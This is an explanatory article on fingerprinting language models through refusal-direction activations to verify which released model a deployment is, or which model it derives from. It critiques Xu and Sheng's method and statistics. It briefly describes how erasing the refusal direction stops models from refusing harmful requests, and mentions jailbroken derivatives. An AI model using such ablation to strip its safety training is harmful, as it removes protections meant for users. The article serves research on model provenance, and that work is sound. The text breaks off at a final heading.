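# Activation Directions as Fingerprints for Verifying a Model's Identity

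## What it means for a deployed model to be the released one

Verifying a language model's identity means establishing which model is running behind a given name, or which earlier model it came from. A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. The developer stores them in files, and anyone with the files can run or change the model. Companies fine-tune released models (train them further on their own data), merge them with others, compress them and sell access to the result. Customers usually reach a model through an API, which accepts a prompt and returns text, so they see only a name and an answer.

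A deployed model's name can be misleading. In September 2026 the Saudi company HUMAIN presented its new HUMAIN M3 as a "100% Saudi Model". Readers noticed that its parameter counts exactly matched those of MiniMax M3, a Chinese open model, and the man who had announced the release then confirmed that HUMAIN had built on it, according to Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026). *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases from 2024. In one, a team published a model called Llama3-V without crediting the model it was derived from. In the other, an internal model of the French company Mistral leaked through a partner's employee. Buyers of API access face a different problem. Many pay a relay, a reseller that passes requests on to another provider. The relay can save money by quietly sending some requests to a cheaper model, and, as *KBF* (2026) points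 out, its users cannot directly verify which model serves them.

### Five relations between two models

Call the model that the developer released the source model, and the one in question the suspect model. The suspect can stand in any of five relations to the source:

- the same file: the two sets of weights agree bit for bit.
- the same weights on different hardware: the provider runs the released file, but on other chips or with other settings than the developer. Outputs can then differ even with identical software and prompts, because chips add numbers in different orders and so round differently, as Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, explain.
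- a quantised copy: someone has stored the weights at lower precision to save memory and cost. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example of the rounding: the value 1.00012 survives almost intact in a 32-bit format and becomes 1.0 in the usual 16-bit ones. Quantised copies often go down to four bits.
- a derivative: someone has modified the source model's weights, for instance by fine-tuning, by merging them with another model's, or by pruning, which deletes some of them.
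- an independently trained model of the same architecture: its layers have the same number and shape, but its developer trained it from scratch and used none of the source model's weights.

Researchers differ on which changes make a model a derivative of the released one. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, count quantised copies as derivatives, which makes sense for someone tracing stolen weights. A customer cares more about whether the change was a legitimate way of running the model. An honest provider may well serve the advertised model differently from how an auditor would run it, and *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that an auditor who relies on a single reference set-up confuses such choices with substitution.

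### What a hash can settle

A cryptographic hash function provides an exact test of whether two files are the same. It turns a file of practically any length into a short string of bits, called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest. According to NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), any change to the input will, with very high probability, give a different digest, and finding two inputs with the same digest is computationally infeasible. The developer publishes the digest, and the recipient computes it again from the downloaded file. If the two digests match, the files are the same for all practical purposes.

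*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists every file of a model (weights, configuration, and the tokeniser that cuts text into units) with its hash, and puts one digital signature over the whole list. A successful check confirms who published the model and that nobody has altered it since. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue this way. IBM also offers an experimental signature check, and tells users to make sure first that they have not added, removed or modified any files.

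That strictness also limits the method, because digests don't measure similarity. If one bit of one weight changes, the new digest resembles the old one no more than an unrelated model's does. A quantised copy, a derivative and an independently trained model therefore all produce a mismatch, and so do identical weights saved in another file format. If the weights are the same but the hardware differs, the file's hash still matches. However, only someone who can read the provider's disk can compute that hash, and the file on the disk may not be the one answering requests. Hashing the model's outputs doesn't work either, since harmless rounding changes them. To verify any relation beyond the first, a verifier needs a quantity that changes slightly when the model changes slightly.

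### Hidden states and the directions between them

Such quantities can come from inside the model. A language model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a series of layers, often several dozen. Each layer updates every list using its weights and the lists for earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into probabilities for the next token. The list for one token after a given layer is called a hidden state. In large models it has several thousand entries, so one can treat it as a point, or vector, in a space with that many dimensions.

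A single hidden state mixes everything the model has registered about the text so far: language, topic, length, tone. To isolate one property, researchers take two groups of prompts that differ in it and subtract the averages. Write $h(p)$ for the hidden state at a chosen layer and token when the model reads prompt $p$, and let $A$ and $B$ be the two groups. The difference in means is

$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{p \in A} h(p) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} h(p).$$

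Whatever the groups have in common cancels. Dividing $r$ by its length $\|r\|$ gives a vector of length 1, the activation direction $\hat r$. The cosine of the angle between two models' directions measures how closely they align. For vectors of length 1, it equals the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. It is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite.

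Suppose a toy model's hidden states each have three numbers. Two harmful prompts give (3, 1, 2) and (5, 3, 2), and two harmless prompts give (1, 1, 0) and (3, −1, 2).

- The harmful mean is (4, 2, 2) and the harmless mean is (2, 0, 1).
- Their difference is (2, 2, 1), with length √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3.
- The activation direction is therefore (2/3, 2/3, 1/3).

If a second model run on the same four prompts has the direction (2/3, 1/3, 2/3), its cosine similarity with the first model's direction is 4/9 + 2/9 + 2/9 = 8/9, or about 0.89, which is an angle of about 27 degrees. A third model with the direction (1/3, −2/3, 2/3) would have a similarity of 2/9 − 4/9 + 2/9 = 0 with the first.

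The calculation discards much of the information in the hidden states. Adding 10 to the first entry of all four hidden states, or doubling every entry, leaves the direction unchanged. A cosine of 1 therefore shows that two directions agree, but two different models could both have that direction. The sum also multiplies each entry of one direction by the entry in the same position in the other, which makes sense only if the entries play the same roles in both models. Derivatives usually inherit those roles from the source model, but there is no reason to expect separately trained models to share them.

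### The refusal direction

The direction most relevant to identity checks came from research on safety training. Developers train chat models to decline dangerous requests, and Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how the models do this in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They subtracted the model's mean activation over 128 harmless instructions from its mean over 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at each token that the chat template adds after the user's text. This gave one candidate vector per layer and token position. They then tested all the candidates on other instructions and kept the one that best controlled refusal while otherwise changing the model's behaviour little.

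The researchers controlled refusal in two ways. They erased the direction by replacing every hidden state $x$ with $x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$, or they added $r$ to the hidden states at one layer. In 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, erasing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused a request for the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

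Later work has kept the method but corrected the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner et al., 2025) found several independent directions that control refusal, as well as cones of such directions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) found that models represent the harmfulness of a request along one direction and the decision to refuse it along another. Pushing a model along the first made it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the second tended to produce refusals without changing that judgement. The difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts is still called the "refusal direction", though it probably contains both harmfulness and refusal.

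Comparing refusal directions between two models is meaningful only if both directions were computed from the same prompts. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of non-compliance, including responses to hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too incomplete to answer. Within one model, Gemma-2-9B-it, typical cosines between these directions were 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. A cosine of 0.5 can therefore result from a change of prompts alone, even if the model is unchanged. Steering along any of the directions raised refusals in nearly the same way, which helps explain why a single direction had looked sufficient.

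Model families differ as well. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) measured how safety training moves hidden states, subtracted the movement shared by all prompts, and compared the main direction of what remained with the refusal direction. The cosine was 0.86 in a Gemma model and 0.77 in a Llama model, but only 0.50 in a Qwen model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found no single direction in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B whose removal reliably turned refusals into coherent answers. Erasing the direction read at the end of the prompt did so for only 4 percent of refusals. Erasing another direction, averaged over the model's written reasoning, removed 88 percent of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent.

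These results weaken the claim that one direction governs refusal, but they matter less for using that direction to identify a model. A difference in means exists for any model and any two groups of prompts whose average activations differ, whether or not it controls anything. To identify a model, it only has to be nearly the same in related models and different in unrelated ones. The results do weaken one argument for expecting the direction to survive changes to the model, because if refusal does not depend on the direction, a modified model could lose the direction and still refuse.

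### Fingerprints and planted marks

A fingerprint is a compact quantity computed from a model to recognise it or its derivatives. It can be a single activation direction or, as in Xu and Sheng, a combination of directions from many layers. The probe set is the fixed set of prompts given to both models.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, name two properties that an effective fingerprint needs. Robustness means that derivatives of the source model remain highly similar to it after their makers have modified them. Uniqueness means that unrelated models have low similarity to the source model, even if they share its architecture. These properties are in tension, because a fingerprint coarse enough to survive any fine-tuning may also match unrelated models, and one fine enough to exclude every unrelated model may fail to match derivatives.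 Xu and Sheng add a practical requirement that the fingerprint require little computation to produce and compare.

Reading hidden states requires white-box access, which means access to the model's weights or to its internal activity as it runs. Anyone can get this access to a model with published weights. An API customer has black-box access, so they can only send prompts and receive text, and they cannot compute an activation direction without the provider's help.

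Developers can also plant a mark before release, either by training the model to give a secret answer to a secret question or by writing a pattern into the weights. Xu and colleagues call such marks invasive fingerprints and call those read from an unmodified model intrinsic. Many other researchers call the first kind watermarks and only the second kind fingerprints, which is clearer. A secret question has the advantage of working through an API. But planting a mark may affect the model's performance, as Tang and colleagues note, and it can't be done for a model already in circulation, whereas a fingerprint can be taken from any model whose weights are available.

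Xu and Sheng compared the two approaches on 48 modified models from six families. Two methods that rely on secret answers succeeded in 52.1 and 58.3 percent of cases, while three white-box fingerprints, including their own, identified the right family every time. Part of the gap exists because choosing the nearest of six known candidates is easier than getting an exact answer from a model that someone has since retrained.

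### Two questions, two kinds of evidence

A verifier may want to know whether a suspect model descends from the source model, or whether it is exactly the source model. The answers depend on which of the five relations holds between the two models.

| Relation to the source model | Hash of the weights file | Does it descend from the source model? | Is it exactly the source model? |
|---|---|---|---|
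| Same file | matches | yes | yes |
| Same weights, different hardware | matches, if the verifier can read the file | yes | yes, though outputs may differ |
| Quantised copy | differs | yes | depends on what the provider promised |
| Derivative | differs | yes | no |
| Independently trained, same architecture | differs | no | no |

A robust fingerprint is useful for showing that one model descends from another, but its robustness makes it less useful for showing that the two are exactly the same. In the toy model, suppose a suspect's difference in means is (2.1, 1.9, 1.0) and the source model's was (2, 2, 1). The cosine similarity is 0.999. Rounding on another chip could cause a difference that small, but so could quantisation or a light fine-tune that taught the model something its developer never intended. To tell these apart, the verifier has to know how much the score varies between runs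 of the same weights, and whether the changes that matter would push it outside that range.

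## How a fingerprint is made from the refusal direction

In the toy model, the direction came from four prompts and a single layer. Anyone who fingerprints a real model has to decide which prompts to use, which token to read and which layers to include, and each choice changes the result. Xu and Sheng published a full procedure in February 2026. They kept the difference in means that Arditi and colleagues had used to study refusal, but left out the search for the layer and token that best control refusal. They read the last token of every prompt and averaged over most of the layers. Each prompt requires one pass through the model, which never has to generate any text.

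### From prompts to a single vector

The probe set has about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts. The harmful ones come from safety benchmarks such as AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and the harmless ones from collections of ordinary instructions and chats such as Alpaca and ShareGPT. For each prompt $p$, the verifier records the hidden state of the last token after every layer $\ell$, written $z_\ell(p)$. Each token's hidden state depends only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole prompt.

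At each layer, the verifier subtracts the mean over the harmless prompts, $b_\ell$, from the mean over the harmful ones, $a_\ell$, and scales the result to length 1:

$$r_\ell = \frac{a_\ell - b_\ell}{\|a_\ell - b_\ell\|}.$$

This gives one refusal direction per layer. Xu and Sheng then discard some layers at both ends of the model, because the earliest may reflect quirks of how the text was cut into tokens and the last may reflect the details of producing output. A parameter $\alpha$ sets the share of layers to keep. In a model with $L$ layers, they drop

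$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{L(1-\alpha)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

layers from each end, where the brackets mean rounding down. They set $\alpha$ to 0.9. For a model with 32 layers, $k$ is 1.6 rounded down to 1, so layers 2 to 31 remain.

The last step averages the remaining directions and scales the average to length 1. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of layers kept, then

$$f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{L}} r_\ell, \qquad \hat f = \frac{f}{\|f\|}.$$

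The vector $\hat f$ is the fingerprint. Suppose the toy model has two layers, with directions (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). Their average is (2/3, 1/2, 1/2), which has length 0.97, and dividing by that length gives the fingerprint (0.69, 0.51, 0.51).

This average weights every layer equally, even though harmful and harmless prompts may be much further apart at some layers than at others. The length of $f$ before the final scaling measures how closely the layers' directions align. It would be 1 if all the directions were the same, and about 0.18 for 30 layers with mutually perpendicular directions. The procedure does not include a test of whether the resulting vector controls refusal.

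To compare a suspect model with a source model, the verifier takes the cosine similarity of their fingerprints. If there are several possible source models, the verifier picks the one with the highest score. This would produce a match even if the true source is not among the candidates, so Xu and Sheng suggest rejecting any match that scores below a threshold such as 0.2.

### Shortening the fingerprint with SimHash

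A developer may want others to be able to check for matches without seeing the vector. To allow this, Xu and Sheng use SimHash (Charikar, 2002, *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*) to convert each fingerprint into a short string of bits. Unlike SHA-256, SimHash converts similar vectors into similar strings.

To produce one bit, the verifier draws a random vector $g$ with normally distributed entries and writes 1 if $g \cdot \hat f$ is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. The vector $g$ defines a flat boundary through the origin, and the bit shows which side the fingerprint is on. The verifier repeats this with $k$ random vectors to get $k$ bits, and must use the same vectors for both models' fingerprints.

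Two fingerprints separated by an angle $\theta$ get different bits only when the boundary passes between them. The boundary cuts the two-dimensional plane containing both fingerprints along a line through the origin, and every orientation of this line is equally likely. Turning the line through 180 degrees, or $\pi$ radians, covers all the orientations, and the line separates the fingerprints for $\theta$ of those $\pi$ radians. The bits therefore differ with probability $\theta/\pi$ and match with probability $1 - \theta/\pi$.

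Perpendicular vectors thus match on half their bits. Xu and Sheng rescale the share of matching bits, $S_{\text{raw}}$, so that this case scores 0:

$$S_{\text{adj}} = 2\left(S_{\text{raw}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right), \qquad \mathbb{E}[S_{\text{adj}}] = 2\left(1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi} - \frac{1}{2}\right) = 1 - \frac{2\theta}{\pi}.$$

For example, the reported cosine between Llama-3.1-8B and a quantised copy is 0.982. The angle is 0.190 radians, or about 11 degrees, so the expected SimHash score is 1 − 0.380/3.142, or about 0.88. The reported score is 0.875.

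For angles between 0 and 90 degrees, the expected SimHash score is always lower than the cosine, so a threshold chosen for one doesn't suit the other. SimHash scores contain random error, which shrinks as the number of bits grows. A merged model with a cosine of 0.779 should score about 0.57, but its reported score is 0.500. That gap is nearly two standard deviations for a 512-bit hash, the length that Xu and Sheng state, but less than one for a 128-bit hash. Their other results suggest that they used 128 bits. A $k$-bit hash can only produce adjusted scores in steps of $2/k$, and all the scores in their two tables of pairwise comparisons are multiples of 1/64. With 512 bits, some scores should have fallen between those multiples.

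They also propose that the owner of a private model publish its hash with a zero-knowledge proof, which would let others verify that the hash came from the owner's weights without seeing the weights. They describe this scheme as theoretical and note that such proofs are hard to scale to large models.

### The test on 76 models

In their main test, Xu and Sheng checked whether the fingerprint could assign 76 modified models to the right one of six families. They chose the models by their number of likes on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. The modifications were quantisation, fine-tuning, merging, and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained while the original weights stay fixed. For each model, they computed a SimHash, compared it with the hashes of the six families and picked the family with the highest score. All 76 choices were correct, whereas random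 guessing would get about 13 right.

The 76 successes without a failure came from popular models, not a random sample, so they don't establish the error rate below about 4 percent, with 95 percent confidence, that a random sample would imply. The makers of popular models usually say openly what they built on, but the people a developer most wants to catch do not.

The test was also easier than it looks, because hidden size alone probably ruled out most of the wrong families for most of the 76 models. A model's hidden size is the number of entries in its fingerprint, and two fingerprints have a cosine only if they have the same number of entries. Quantisation, adapters, fine-tuning and ordinary merging leave the hidden size unchanged. The base models range from Gemma with 2 billion parameters to Llama-3.1 with 70 billion, and larger models generally have larger hidden sizes. Xu and Sheng don't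 list the hidden sizes, but *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) reports 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and 2,048 for a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters.

SimHash produces the same number of bits whatever a model's hidden size, which makes a difference in hidden size easy to miss. Vectors of different lengths can't be hashed with the same random vectors, so their bits match only by chance and the score is close to zero. That score reflects the difference in length, not how either model represents harmful requests. A verifier could learn as much by reading the hidden size in each model's configuration file, and Xu and Sheng do not report how well that check would have done. A harder test would include only candidates with the same hidden size and number of layers.

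There is also a problem with the margins, the gaps between the best and second-best scores. Xu and Sheng report the average margin for each kind of modification and, in a separate robustness test, SimHash scores between modified models and their sources for seven base models.

| Modification | Average margin | Highest SimHash score in the robustness test |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 0.951 | 0.875 |
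| Adapters | 0.842 | 0.793 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.823 | 0.801 |
| Merging | 0.796 | 0.612 |

Every margin in the table is larger than even the highest score. A margin can be larger than the best score only if the second-best score, here the highest among five wrong families, is negative. If those five scores scatter around zero, all of them will be negative only about one time in 32, so the average margin should be slightly lower than the average best score.

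Xu and Sheng may have calculated the margins from cosines, although they describe the test as using SimHash. That would explain the first three rows but not merging, where the highest cosine in the robustness test was 0.785. The 76 models may also have included merges much closer to their sources than those in the robustness test. The published details are not enough to tell. Xu and Sheng refer readers to an appendix for the identifiers of all the models, but it lists only eight modified ones, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Two of these are jailbroken, one is pruned and one is distilled (trained to imitate another model), so at most four can belong to the identification test, and other researchers can't repeat it.

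The 76 identifications mostly show that the fingerprint survives ordinary modifications well enough to distinguish the correct family from candidates that were easy to exclude. That doesn't make the identifications wrong, and the correct family may well have been the closest match by a wide margin every time.

The 48-model comparison has a similar limitation. The two other white-box methods that scored 100 percent were HuRef, which works from the weights, and REEF, which compares how two models represent the same inputs. The test is therefore too easy to rank the three methods, and Xu and Sheng accept that theirs is no more accurate. They argue that it has other advantages, including that it reacts to tampering with safety training and is small. At 16 bits per entry, the fingerprint of Llama-3.1-8B takes up only about 8 kilobytes, and a 512-bit hash takes up 64 bytes.

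### How many prompts are enough

Ten thousand prompts are far more than necessary. When Xu and Sheng used only 500, the fingerprint had a cosine similarity above 0.98 with the one from the full set.

Independent results make a cosine above 0.98 believable. Joad and colleagues computed a reference direction for Gemma-2-9B-it from about 20,000 prompts, then recomputed it 100 times, using only 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts each time. The average cosine with the reference was 0.96 and the lowest was 0.90. Sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, and the tangent of the angle between the two directions should be too. Going from 64 prompts to 500 would therefore reduce the tangent from 0.29 (a cosine of 0.96) to about 0.10 (a cosine of about 0.995). This is only a rough check, because the two experiments used different models and layers.

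Xu and Sheng also varied the share of layers they kept. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent for every $\alpha$ from 0.3 to 0.7, which for a 32-layer model means from the middle 10 layers to the middle 24. Oddly, this range leaves out 0.9, the value they used in the other experiments. And if hidden size already rules out many of the wrong families, accuracy would stay high for almost any choice of layers, so this experiment shows little about which choice is best.

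A cosine of 0.98 is high enough to recognise a model's family, but not to check that a model is exactly the released one, because the cosines between a model and its quantised copy are about as high. If a developer and a verifier each draw their own 500 prompts from the same benchmarks, their fingerprints of identical weights could differ as much as those of a model and its quantised copy. Using the same 500 prompts avoids this problem, because any oddity in the sample then affects both fingerprints in the same way.

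### Why both sides need the same recipe

Drawing prompts from different sources changes the direction more than random sampling does. In another experiment, Joad and colleagues computed two directions for the same model, each by contrasting harmful prompts that it refused with harmless ones that it answered. One set of prompts came from their large pool and the other from XSTest, a benchmark designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. The average cosine between the two directions was only 0.70. A verifier who didn't know that the prompts came from different sources might mistake such a score for the effect of heavy modification.

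The choice of token can matter even more, because the chat template adds a few tokens after the user's text. Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states at the last token of the instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token of the whole input clustered by whether the model was going to refuse. The directions from the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Xu and Sheng use "the final token" but don't say whether they applied the chat template. Two people following their description could therefore use different tokens when testing the same model, and might wrongly conclude that they had tested two unrelated models.

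Researchers who start from the method of Arditi and colleagues still make different choices. For example, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) adds a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's text) and computes separate directions at three depths.

| Work | Prompts (harmful + harmless) | Token | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | 128 + 128 | a template token, chosen by testing | one, chosen by testing |
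| Xu and Sheng | about 5,000 + 5,000 | last token | average of the middle 90 percent |
| Joad and colleagues, for Gemma | 32 + 32 | template token just before the response | layer 20 |
| *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* | 450 + 450 | last token | three, kept separate |

All four produce a direction that could reasonably be called the model's refusal direction, but the cosine similarity between directions from two different rows would reflect both differences in method and differences between models.

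A developer who publishes a fingerprint therefore also has to publish the exact prompts, the template and any system prompt, the token position, the layers and the numerical precision used to make it. Xu and Sheng attach a record to each fingerprint that covers the hidden size, the layers and the number of prompts, but not the prompts themselves or the template. A reader could not reconstruct the prompts from the paper either, because it names its sources only as examples. JailbreakBench, one of the two sources it gives for the 5,000 harmful prompts, contains just 100 harmful instructions.

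If the suspect is a fine-tuned model, whoever fine-tuned it may also have changed the template. Running each model with its own template would then make them look less alike than their weights are. To compare weights, it makes more sense to give both models exactly the same tokens.

### Many vectors can have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath raise what seems to be a more basic objection. They argue that steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, are never unique. If many different vectors have the same effect, using one of them to identify a model may seem arbitrary.

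Their argument starts from the fact that a small change $v$ to a hidden state changes the model's output scores by approximately $Jv$, where the matrix $J$ records how sensitive each score is to each entry of the hidden state. Suppose there is some direction $v_0$ to which the output is insensitive, so that $Jv_0 = 0$. Then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv,$$

and adding $v + v_0$ has the same effect as adding $v$. Any multiple of $v_0$ would do as well, which makes the number of equivalent vectors infinite. If the toy model's output depended only on the first two entries, for instance, then (2, 2, 1) and (2, 2, −5) would steer it identically, although the cosine between them is only 0.17.

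Venkatesh and Kurapath derived steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness and formality, in a Llama and a Qwen model. They computed each vector in two ways from the same 50 pairs of prompts: as the difference in means, and as the first principal component, which is the direction along which the hidden states vary most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet steering with either gave similar scores for the trait. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, but even ignoring sign, no cosine exceeded 0.54, so no pair was close to parallel.

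The evidence that the effects are truly equivalent is weaker. Venkatesh and Kurapath also added a perpendicular vector of the same length as the steering vector and measured how far the model's raw output scores moved. In the Qwen model, the scores moved about as far as they had with the original steering. So the outputs did change, even though the classifiers' ratings of politeness and the other traits hardly did. The abstract of another version of the work, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, lists conditions under which a unique vector could be recovered, including sparsity and consistency across layers. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether constraints such as sparsity would make this possible.

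It matters less for fingerprinting than it first appears that many vectors may make the model refuse. The verifier calculates the fingerprint directly from the hidden states, as the difference between two averages at given layers for given prompts, so it has exactly one value, apart from rounding. The large gap between the two methods is one more reason to fix the procedure in advance, but once both sides have done so, non-uniqueness does not make the score ambiguous.

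If many directions can produce the same refusals, two models could refuse the same requests and still have very different fingerprints. This counts against reading the score as a measure of behaviour, although Xu and Sheng call their fingerprint behavioural and describe it as bound to the model's safety training.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also show that changing a model's weights can change its direction without changing its outputs. If someone multiplies the hidden states at one layer of a simple network by an invertible matrix $A$, and the next layer's weights by its inverse, the outputs stay exactly the same, but every direction $v$ at that layer becomes $Av$. In the simplest case, $A$ swaps two entries. If someone swapped the second and third entries of the toy model's hidden states and adjusted the next layer to match, its direction would change from (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) to (2/3, 1/3, 2/3).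 The altered model would answer every prompt as before, but the similarity between its direction and the original would be 0.89.

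## What score two unrelated models get

Swapping two entries in the toy model lowered its similarity to the original to 0.89, which is not high for vectors with only three entries. The cosine between two random directions in three-dimensional space is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so one pair in 18 scores 8/9 (about 0.89) or more. Two random directions with 4,096 entries would practically never score that high. To interpret a score, a verifier therefore has to know what unrelated models get. That depends on the number of entries and on whether all models' vectors share some feature for reasons other than copying.

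### Random directions in many dimensions

Let $u$ and $v$ be two directions of length 1 with $d$ entries each, and suppose that every orientation is equally likely. Turning both together doesn't change the angle between them, so one can turn them until $v$ equals (1, 0, …, 0). The cosine is then simply $u_1$, the first entry of $u$. Since $u$ has length 1,

$$u_1^2 + u_2^2 + \dots + u_d^2 = 1.$$

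No entry is special, so each of these $d$ squares has the same average, $1/d$. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so $u_1$ itself averages 0. Its standard deviation is therefore

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[u_1^2]} = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}.$$

When $d$ is large, the cosines closely follow a normal distribution, and their average absolute value is about $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80, times the standard deviation. For vectors with 4,096 entries, the standard deviation is 1/64, or 0.0156, so the average absolute value is 0.0125. About two-thirds of random pairs are within 0.9 degrees of perpendicular.

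| Number of entries | Standard deviation of the cosine | Average absolute value | Standard deviations from 0 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.500 | 0.3 |
| 2,048 | 0.0221 | 0.0176 | 9.1 |
| 4,096 | 0.0156 | 0.0125 | 12.8 |
| 8,192 | 0.0110 | 0.0088 | 18.1 |

### Eight independently trained models

To test uniqueness, Xu and Sheng compared the refusal-direction fingerprints of eight independently trained models with roughly 7 billion parameters: Mistral, Granite, InternLM2, Baichuan2, Qwen2.5, Llama 2, BLOOM and Llama 3.1. The cosine similarities of the 28 pairs look just like those of random directions.

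| | Random directions, 4,096 entries | The 28 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0 | 0.004 |
| Average absolute value | 0.0125 | 0.0115 |
| Root mean square | 0.0156 | 0.0146 |
| Share between −0.0156 and 0.0156 | 68 percent | 68 percent |
| Largest absolute value among 28 | typically about 0.035 | 0.031 |

The paper's text gives an average absolute value below 0.01. The values in its table imply a slightly higher average, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.

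We should expect scores like these if separate training runs assign coordinates arbitrarily. Training starts from random weights, and nothing in the architecture or the data determines which entry of the hidden state will carry which information. The swapped toy model showed that a network can give exactly the same answers with its entries in another order. Each run ends up with one of an enormous number of equivalent arrangements, so entry 17 in Mistral has no particular connection with entry 17 in BLOOM. Averaging over layers doesn't change this, because the average still uses each model's own coordinates.

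If coordinates are arbitrary, a direction unrelated to refusal, such as one that separates French prompts from English ones, should also score close to zero between unrelated models. Xu and Sheng attribute the distinctness of their fingerprint to patterns that safety training leaves in each model family, but their table gives no particular support to that idea. Two models could even represent harmful requests identically except for the order of the entries and still score about zero.

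It is also unclear how Xu and Sheng compared Qwen2.5-7B with the other models. Its hidden size is 3,584, whereas Llama-3.1-8B and the usual versions of the other six at this scale have 4,096. An ordinary cosine requires vectors of equal length, and Xu and Sheng don't mention the mismatch. They might have dropped 512 entries from the longer fingerprints or added 512 zeros to the shorter one. With unrelated models, either method gives scores near zero with a standard deviation of 0.016 or 0.017, so the results don't show which they used.

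Qwen2.5's seven scores, which range from −0.014 to 0.020, are therefore uninformative. Almost any list of 3,584 numbers would have scored about the same after the same treatment. The comparison with chance holds without them, since the other 21 pairs have an average absolute cosine of 0.0122, even closer to the predicted 0.0125.

### How safe a threshold of 0.2 is

For directions with 4,096 entries, the threshold of 0.2 that Xu and Sheng suggest is about 13 standard deviations above zero, and two random directions would exceed it with a probability of less than 1 in $10^{36}$. They would exceed even a threshold of 0.08 less than once in a million comparisons.

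These tiny probabilities apply to random directions, and real models' directions may not be random in the required sense. The 28 pairs can't establish a very low error rate by themselves. Even if all the pairs were independent, seeing no score above 0.2 would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than about one in ten unrelated pairs score that high. The argument for a much lower rate is geometric and relies on two assumptions.

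One is that the models' directions have no shared offset, meaning a component that points the same way in all of them. If every model's direction had a component of size $c$ along some common direction and were otherwise random, the average cosine between unrelated models would be $c^2$, because the random parts contribute nothing on average. A component of 0.45 would raise the average to 0.2. The average cosine in the table is 0.004, with a standard error of about 0.003, so there is no sign of a shared offset.

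The geometry also applies only if no small group of entries dominates the directions. Language models' hidden states often contain a few entries far larger than the rest, and some of that imbalance might remain after subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful one. If both directions were zero outside the same 25 entries, the standard deviation would be at least 1/√25, or 0.2, and the threshold would be at most one standard deviation from zero.

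Directions from independently trained models are unlikely to have their largest entries in the same positions, but occasional coincidences could still matter. Suppose that one entry accounts for half of each direction's squared length, and that its position is arbitrary. The positions would coincide about once in 4,096 comparisons, giving a cosine of about 0.5 or −0.5. Roughly one unrelated pair in 8,000 would exceed the threshold, which is far more than the normal distribution predicts. A table of 28 pairs would probably not reveal the problem, but a verifier can check for it by looking at the size of the largest entries in the two fingerprints.

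A threshold of 0.2 is much less safe for SimHash scores, which Xu and Sheng used in their test on 76 models. For perpendicular fingerprints, the adjusted score of a $k$-bit hash has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{k}$, which is 0.044 for 512 bits and 0.088 for 128. The SimHash scores of the 28 unrelated pairs range from −0.172 to 0.125. Their root mean square is 0.083, close to the 128-bit value, which is further evidence that the hashes had 128 bits and not the stated 512.

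With 128-bit hashes, the threshold of 0.2 is only 2.3 standard deviations above zero. About 1.4 percent of unrelated pairs would exceed it, and an unrelated model checked against six families would have roughly an 8 percent chance of a false match. With 512 bits, only about 3 in a million unrelated pairs would exceed it. None of the 28 pairs exceeds 0.2 under either measure, so Xu and Sheng are right that the threshold rejects them all, but using it with hashes requires longer ones than they seem to have used.

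### The Solar Open dispute

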